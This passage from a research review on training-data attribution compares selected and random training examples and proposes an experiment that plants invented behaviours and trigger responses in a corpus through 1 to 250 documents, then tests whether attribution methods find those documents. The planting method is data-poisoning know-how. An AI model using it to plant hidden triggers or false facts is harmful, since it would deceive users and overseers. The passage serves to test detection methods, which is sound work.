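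Comparing selected examples with random ones can mislead if the two sets differ in obvious ways. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026), a model trained on the 1,000 examples with the highest raw influence scored 26 per cent on school mathematics problems, against 39 per cent for one trained on random examples. The selected examples all came from one dataset and had prompts of similar length. Random examples matched for length also did worse than ordinary random ones, so length accounted for part of the gap. Choosing examples from several strata of the data raised the score to 55 per cent. A fair control should match the selected examples for length and source.

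### A proposed test

The protocol below is a synthesis of the findings in this and earlier sections, not a procedure that any one study has carried out.

Researchers would first plant invented behaviours in a training corpus, such as stating a made-up fact or giving a harmless response to a trigger. The model must not be able to guess these behaviours, or it might show them even without the documents that teach them. Each behaviour would appear in 1, 10, 50 or 250 documents scattered through training. The corpus would also contain documents that mention the same names or triggers without teaching the behaviour, since many methods could otherwise find the right documents just by matching the subject.

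An experiment that varies only the number of documents can't show why a method fails, because adding copies of a document usually lowers each copy's leverage and loss and makes the group more redundant. To find the cause, the experiment has to vary leverage, loss and redundancy separately.

| Property | How to vary it | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Add ordinary documents that use the same names and format | The planted documents |
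| Loss | Score the same documents at checkpoints before and after the model has fitted them | The documents and the training run |
| Redundancy | Let all the documents in a group teach one rule, or let each teach a different unguessable fact | The number and length of the documents |

These controls are imperfect. Clarke and colleagues found that clean documents can strengthen a planted behaviour, so researchers would have to measure the true effect in each condition instead of assuming it. They also could not compute leverage exactly in a large network, only estimate it, and the estimate would depend on the damping.

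One model can hold many unrelated behaviours, so they can be tested together. Four group sizes, two levels of leverage and two of redundancy give 16 conditions. Ten behaviours per condition make 160, each with its own group of planted documents. The groups would total 12,440 documents, or about 1.2 per cent of a corpus of a million. Each retrained model would leave out every document from a random half of the groups. This corrects the blind spot of the LDS, because each group is completely absent from about half of the models. Thirty-two models would be enough to detect a change of 50 percentage points in any one behaviour, or about 80 after allowing for 160 comparisons.

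Researchers would then give each attribution method a query and the full corpus. They should pair the query with the planted answer and, separately, with an answer in the model's own words, since Jiao and colleagues found that the choice of answer could reduce a good ranking to chance level. They should also try queries without the trigger, since investigators often have only those.

The test would compare every method with random documents matched for length and source, BM25 word search, and a language-model judge that reads the documents. Word search is a necessary baseline because it needs little computation and, as Schoenegger and Roth found, often ranks documents quite differently from gradient methods. Comparison with the judge would show whether influence estimates add anything when the cause is visible in the text. If having the judge read a million documents is too expensive, it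 could read only as many candidates as each method returns.

The main result would be the share of planted documents that each method ranks in its top 100 and top 1,000, reported separately for each condition. With one planted document per behaviour, this share is either zero or one, but the average over 40 such behaviours would have a standard error of at most 8 percentage points. Averaging over all conditions would recreate the problem with the LDS, because success on large groups could hide failure on single documents.

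Finally, researchers would remove the documents that each method flagged and retrain at least 16 models. They would compare these with models retrained without any of the planted documents and models retrained without a matched random set. A second version would replace the flagged documents with neutral text on the same subject, in case other data can produce the behaviour. Removing only some of the planted documents may have no effect, so researchers should report both the behaviour and the number of planted documents that remain.

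The pattern of failures would help identify the cause. If a method finds groups of 50 documents but misses single documents with the same loss and leverage, the small number of documents is the likely reason. If it finds those single documents at an early checkpoint but misses them at a later one, the low-loss penalty is a better explanation. If it correctly estimates that each document in a large group has almost no effect, but removing the whole group eliminates the behaviour, the problem is a specification mismatch.
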